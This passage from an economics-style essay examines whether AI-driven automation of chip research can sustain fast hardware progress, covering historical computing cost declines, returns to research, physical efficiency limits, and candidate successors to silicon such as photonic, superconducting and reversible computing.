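Forethought replies that these delays could shrink. A company in a hurry would start with the improvements that reach AI soonest, such as better software and chip designs that fit existing factories. More capable AI could then find ways to bring new processes and tools into use faster. In Forethought's fastest scenario, months of software progress shorten the delays in chip technology before the chip-technology loop has properly begun.

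Shrinking delays could make a real difference to the mathematics. Ord's proof that growth can't reach infinity in finite time applies when each cycle takes a fixed amount of time. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one is 20% shorter, the lengths of infinitely many cycles add up to

2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 years

so Ord's limit no longer applies. The practical effect is smaller. The first three cycles take 4.9 years instead of 6, and those few cycles may be enough to bring the present kind of chip close to its limits.

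How much AI can shorten delays depends on what causes them. AI could save time on analysis between rounds of test wafers. It could also predict a new process's yield more accurately, which could lead chip companies to adopt the process sooner. But machines would still take time to build and install.

Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number in days, so nature can produce computing hardware very quickly. It accepts that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs the way a chip can, and that flexible hardware may take longer to make. The example is even weaker evidence about existing factories, where a wafer must go through hundreds of steps in order. Managers can cut the time a wafer spends waiting between machines, but speeding up production much further would require different machines.

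## Do new kinds of hardware restore high returns?

The faster AI improves today's chips, the sooner it uses up their remaining room for improvement. After that, returns to research can stay high only if engineers find a different kind of hardware to work on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each way of building computers improves exponentially until its potential runs out, and that a new one always takes over. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such forecasts, describes the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

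Under this reset hypothesis, the difficulty exponent β in the equation for progress is low while a technology is young and rises as it matures, but its successor starts with a low β again. The returns parameter r could then stay high across a series of technologies even if it eventually fell below 1 for each one.

But engineers also have to find the successors, which may get harder too. Bloom and colleagues tested this possibility for the whole American economy. They considered an extreme case in which nobody can improve existing products and all growth comes from new ones, as when electric power followed steam. If new product lines stayed equally easy to find, a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a constant rate. Instead, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

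New product lines therefore did not restore returns in the economy as a whole. Computing might still be an exception, since its r has been far higher than the economy's.

### From relays to microprocessors

Electronic computers need switches that electricity can control. A relay uses an electromagnet to move a metal contact. A vacuum tube controls a current without moving parts, so it switches much faster than a relay. A transistor does the same in a small piece of solid material. Integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip, and a microprocessor is an entire processor on a chip.

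Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell while engineers moved through these technologies. The rates in the table are continuous.

| Period | Newest technology in use | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical calculators, then relays | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% |
| 1955–1965 | Transistors | 43% |
| 1965–1975 | Integrated circuits, then microprocessors | 36% |
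| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 22% |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 61% |

Only the arrival of vacuum tubes coincided with a clear acceleration. When transistors replaced tubes, costs kept falling at about the same rate. They fell more slowly after the first microprocessors appeared in 1971, and Nordhaus could not explain why. Costs fell fastest in the decade that began in 1985, though no new kind of switch appeared then. The faster decline may have been a delayed effect of the microprocessor, which by then was in mass-produced personal computers. Even so, a slow start followed by a speedup 14 years later does not fit the idea that returns are highest at the beginning.

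The record supports the weaker claim that new kinds of hardware keep progress going. Chips now hold billions of transistors, which would have been impossible with vacuum tubes. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Jim Gray, credits the industry with "inventing its way around each successive barrier" for a century.

From data on 49 machines, Kurzweil concluded that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, which would mean the growth rate itself was rising. But the early figures are disputed. Gray's paper gives a doubling time of seven years for 1890 to 1960, and Nordhaus's rate for the years before 1945 implies a doubling time of more than a century. If pre-war progress was as slow as Nordhaus's rate implies, the record shows one large jump in the 1940s rather than a steady acceleration.

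The later figures are also disputed. The economist Arnold Kling cites the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who found that the data behind various versions of Moore's law fit a doubling time closer to three years. Progress since 2001 has also been slower than Kurzweil's trend. Computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs between 2006 and 2015 and every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2022. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over, but AI still runs on silicon transistors.

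Nobody has measured research effort for the early technologies, so none of these cost figures gives a value for r. Between 1945 and 1955, a 45% annual fall in cost would mean an r of 9 if research effort grew by 5% a year, but 2.3 if it grew by 20%. The electronic computer industry hardly existed in 1945, so its research probably grew very quickly. Kurzweil wrote that cheaper computing attracts more resources, which would speed up progress even if the returns to research stayed the same.

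Successors can also take a long time to appear. Manufacturers had made about 900,000 calculating machines by 1920, so better ones would have had a large market. Yet the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. Nordhaus dates the introduction of tubes to 1942, transistors to 1956 and microprocessors to 1971. In the 55 years since, nothing has replaced the silicon transistor. Perhaps successors have become harder to find, or perhaps silicon improved too quickly for any rival to catch up.

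### Changes within silicon

Engineers have kept silicon but replaced many other parts of the technology, including the shape of the transistor. A transistor's gate turns the current in a channel on or off. In older designs, the gate lay on top of a flat channel, and if the channel was very short, current leaked through even when the transistor was off. In 2012, Intel began selling chips in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it, which controls the current better. In the newest transistors, the gate covers all four sides of the channel.

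Fins helped keep Intel's density growing at 35% a year between 2007 and 2014, no faster than the long-run growth of transistor counts. The next transistor shape, with four-sided gates, has done less for density. TSMC's first process to use it, at 2nm, packs only about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than the preceding 3nm process, though it also saves a good deal of power.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography replaced several rounds of patterning with one, giving manufacturers a new approach to a problem that had become very difficult. Density at the frontier grew by 27% a year between 2014 and 2020, when the technology came into use, down from 35% a year between 2007 and 2014. The new machines helped manufacturers keep increasing density but did not restore the earlier pace.

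Stacking chips does less to restore high returns. Two layers hold twice as many transistors in the same area, but a manufacturer has to process twice as much silicon. Two layers of logic also produce twice as much heat, which has to escape through the same surface. Stacking is more useful for memory, which runs cooler, and for shortening the wires between memory and logic.

The move from CPUs to GPUs is the clearest case of new hardware keeping progress from slowing. Coyle and Hampton combined the costs of computing on both, under different assumptions about how quickly users switched. The table gives their results as continuous rates.

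| Share of computing done on GPUs by 2022 | Fall in cost per year, 2005–2015 | Fall in cost per year, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CPUs only) | 21% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 4% |
| 45%, as in the largest supercomputers | 23% | 14% |
| 50%, after 30% annual growth in the share | 21% | 19% |

Users who quickly switched to GPUs avoided most of the slowdown after 2015, but their costs did not fall faster than before. Assuming 7% growth in research effort, r is 2.7 with the switch and 0.5 without it, though part of this difference may reflect engineers moving from CPUs to GPUs.

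AI accelerators take specialization further, with circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers. This allows large gains, but a designer can remove unneeded functions only once. Gains from lower precision can also be made only once.

### Counting new technologies twice

The r of about 5 for 1971–2014 already reflects many such changes. During those years, chipmakers adopted a low-power type of circuit called CMOS, replaced aluminium wires with copper, introduced new insulating materials and began making transistors with fins. The transistor counts include the gains from these changes, and the research budgets include much of their cost.

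Suppose r was 8 just after each change and fell to 2 before the next, with a long-run average of about 5. A forecaster who starts from 5 and raises it because a new kind of transistor is coming counts the change twice. But using 5 would also be a mistake if no more changes were coming, since r would then stay near 2.

The long-run average also comes from a period in which the industry never replaced silicon transistors. Engineers repeatedly replaced parts of the technology, which is some reason for optimism, but replacing the whole could be much harder.

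*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) expresses more confidence that exponential progress will last. It argues that a technology's progress can look like an S-curve over short periods but is exponential over the long run. For example, progress in optical lithography once seemed to flatten out, but the slowdown was temporary. The paper also suggests that Moore's law does not depend on measures of effort such as the number of patents. Taken literally, this would mean a λ close to 0. A simpler explanation is that successive technologies and a growing research effort together kept the long-run curve smooth.

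### How much room is left?

Warnings that silicon is near its limits are now common in the industry. The essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* is more hopeful, but it reports that the industry's official roadmap bases its warning on how small a transistor can usefully get, not on the limits of manufacturing tools. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* expects transistors to stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7nm, which is only a few atoms wide.

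Chips could still become more efficient after that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how many operations a silicon chip could ever do per joule. They added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them. Since nobody knows how low either can go, they drew values at random from plausible ranges. The middle result for 16-bit numbers is 290 trillion operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

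At the middle of their ranges, wires use about as much energy as transistors. Even a switch that used no energy would therefore only double the limit. A successor to silicon has to use less energy both to move data and to switch.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds the 200-fold figure for the current kind of chip to two orders of magnitude, or 100-fold. For other kinds of hardware, it uses Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that physics requires erasing one bit of information to release. Ordinary logic constantly erases bits, because a circuit that turns two numbers into one loses some of the information in them.

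At room temperature, the limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could improve about three-millionfold before reaching the limit, which Forethought rounds to six orders of magnitude.

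At one doubling every two years, a hundredfold gain takes 13 years and a millionfold gain takes 40. If the estimates are right, only a third of the remaining doublings are possible with the current kind of chip, and the rest need hardware that nobody sells yet.

These limits apply to performance per joule, whereas r depends on performance per dollar. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computing. If it is 10%, and chips became a hundred times as efficient while hardware eventually cost almost nothing, performance per dollar could rise a thousandfold. But hardware could stop getting cheaper well before efficiency reached its limit, and performance per dollar would then stall earlier.

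### How a ceiling lowers r

The ceiling in *GATE* slows progress from the start, but a ceiling could also matter only near the end. The simplest equation for that case is

growth rate of H = E^λ × H^(−β) × (1 − H/H_max)

When H is a small fraction of the best possible quality, H_max, the last factor is almost 1 and has little effect. As H gets closer, the factor acts like *GATE*'s brake and raises the difficulty exponent, in this case to

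β + x/(1 − x)

where x is H/H_max, the fraction of the limit that chips have reached. With *GATE*'s more gradual brake, the added term is 1/ln(1/x) instead. The table shows the resulting r when λ is 1 and β is 0.2, which would give an r of 5 without a ceiling.

| Chip quality as a share of the limit | r with a gradual brake | r with a late brake |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| One thousandth | 2.9 | 5.0 |
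| 1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the current kind of chip is at 1% of its limit, r falls to 1 after a 29-fold improvement with the gradual brake and a 44-fold improvement with the late one. The two assumptions give very different values of r today but similar end points.

A successor with a higher limit reverses part of this decline. Suppose silicon has reached 10% of its limit, and engineers switch to hardware that is equally good at first but has a limit 10,000 times higher. With the gradual brake, r rises from 1.6 to 3.5. With the late brake, it rises from 3.2 to 5.0. This assumes that β stays at 0.2, but nobody can measure β for a technology with no commercial history. If problems got harder faster with the new hardware, and its β were 0.5, r could not rise above 2 however high the limit was.

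### What could replace today's chips?

**Computing in memory** reduces the energy chips use to move data. In its most radical form, each memory cell stores a model parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory itself therefore does the multiplications and additions that make up most AI computation.

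Supporters hope for energy savings of tenfold or more. In 2023, IBM researchers demonstrated speech recognition on a chip with 35 million such cells, which did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is close to the 10 trillion that Forethought gives for today's chips, although IBM used an older manufacturing process. The cells are imprecise and their values drift. Converting between currents and digital numbers also uses much of the energy saved. Capacity is another problem, since a model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 3,000 of these chips, even with only one cell per parameter.

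Digital chips that keep memory close to the logic, such as Groq's, are a more modest change and already have customers. Nvidia has paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. But these chips use ordinary transistors, so they share most of silicon's limits, including the stall in memory scaling.

**Photonic computing** uses light instead of electric currents, so many signals of different colours can pass through the same channel at once. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post on possible successors, calls photonics the most promising for this reason. Even if the components cost ten times as much, they might carry a hundred times as much information.

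In 2025, the American company Lightmatter showed a photonic processor running standard AI models. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion per joule for the H100. The processor is an early prototype and could improve a great deal, but optical components can't shrink much below the wavelength of light, so they are far larger than transistors. Light beams also barely affect one another, so the processor still needs electronics for memory and for many steps between multiplications. Optical links between chips are closer to wide use and could reduce the energy needed to move data without replacing the transistor.

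**Superconducting computers** use materials that carry current without resistance when they are very cold. *Cold numbers* (2019) treats the long effort to build them as a case of "presumptive anomaly", in which engineers expect a working technology to fail later and so look for an alternative. Japanese researchers reported a small superconducting processor in 2021 and estimated that its circuits used about 80 times less energy than comparable silicon, even with cooling included.

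That processor handled 4-bit numbers and had about 20,000 switches, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion transistors. Superconducting switches are much larger than transistors, and dense memory that works at such temperatures is hard to build. According to the blog post, "People have tried and failed." Cooling equipment also costs money, so the gain per dollar would be smaller than the gain per joule.

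**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, so Landauer's limit does not apply to it. A related method, adiabatic computing, charges and discharges circuits slowly and recovers some of the energy. Ho and colleagues suggest that AI training on a scale far beyond today's might need it. Vaire, a start-up, hopes to eventually improve energy efficiency 4,000-fold. In 2025 it tested a chip that recovered part of the energy used by simple circuits.

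Reversible computing saves energy by working slowly. If a circuit runs at a tenth of its normal speed and loses a tenth as much energy per operation, the same work requires ten times as many chips. Where energy was 10% of the original cost, total cost would rise about ninefold. According to the blog post, the method may make sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove, but its benefits on Earth are much weaker. The post adds that errors are harder to correct, designs are more complicated and no real machine can be perfectly reversible.

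### Catching up with silicon

Even a technology with a higher limit than silicon has to start below it. Suppose a successor starts with a tenth of silicon's performance per dollar but improves by 60% a year while silicon improves by 35%, both continuously compounded. The successor would take 9.2 years to catch up, compared with 3.8 years if silicon had stopped improving. Investors therefore have little reason to back a successor while silicon is still improving quickly, and the industry may go through a slow period before the new technology is ready.

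Software adds to the gap because developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for GPUs and have chosen AI models that run well on them. A new kind of chip has to run those models efficiently, or its makers have to persuade developers to design different ones. If the chip's circuits suit only one type of model, it may be out of date by the time it reaches customers. AI that writes code well could make switching to new chips much easier, so the software obstacle should shrink sooner than the physical ones.

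The chip-technology loop would leave less time for this. With an r of 5, full automation and a two-year delay before production, newly made chips become 100 times as good in 7.1 years. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took about three decades to go from first experiments to mass production, and it replaced only one part of the process. AI researchers would probably have to start on a successor to silicon long before silicon approached its limit, and they would need laboratories to build and test it in.
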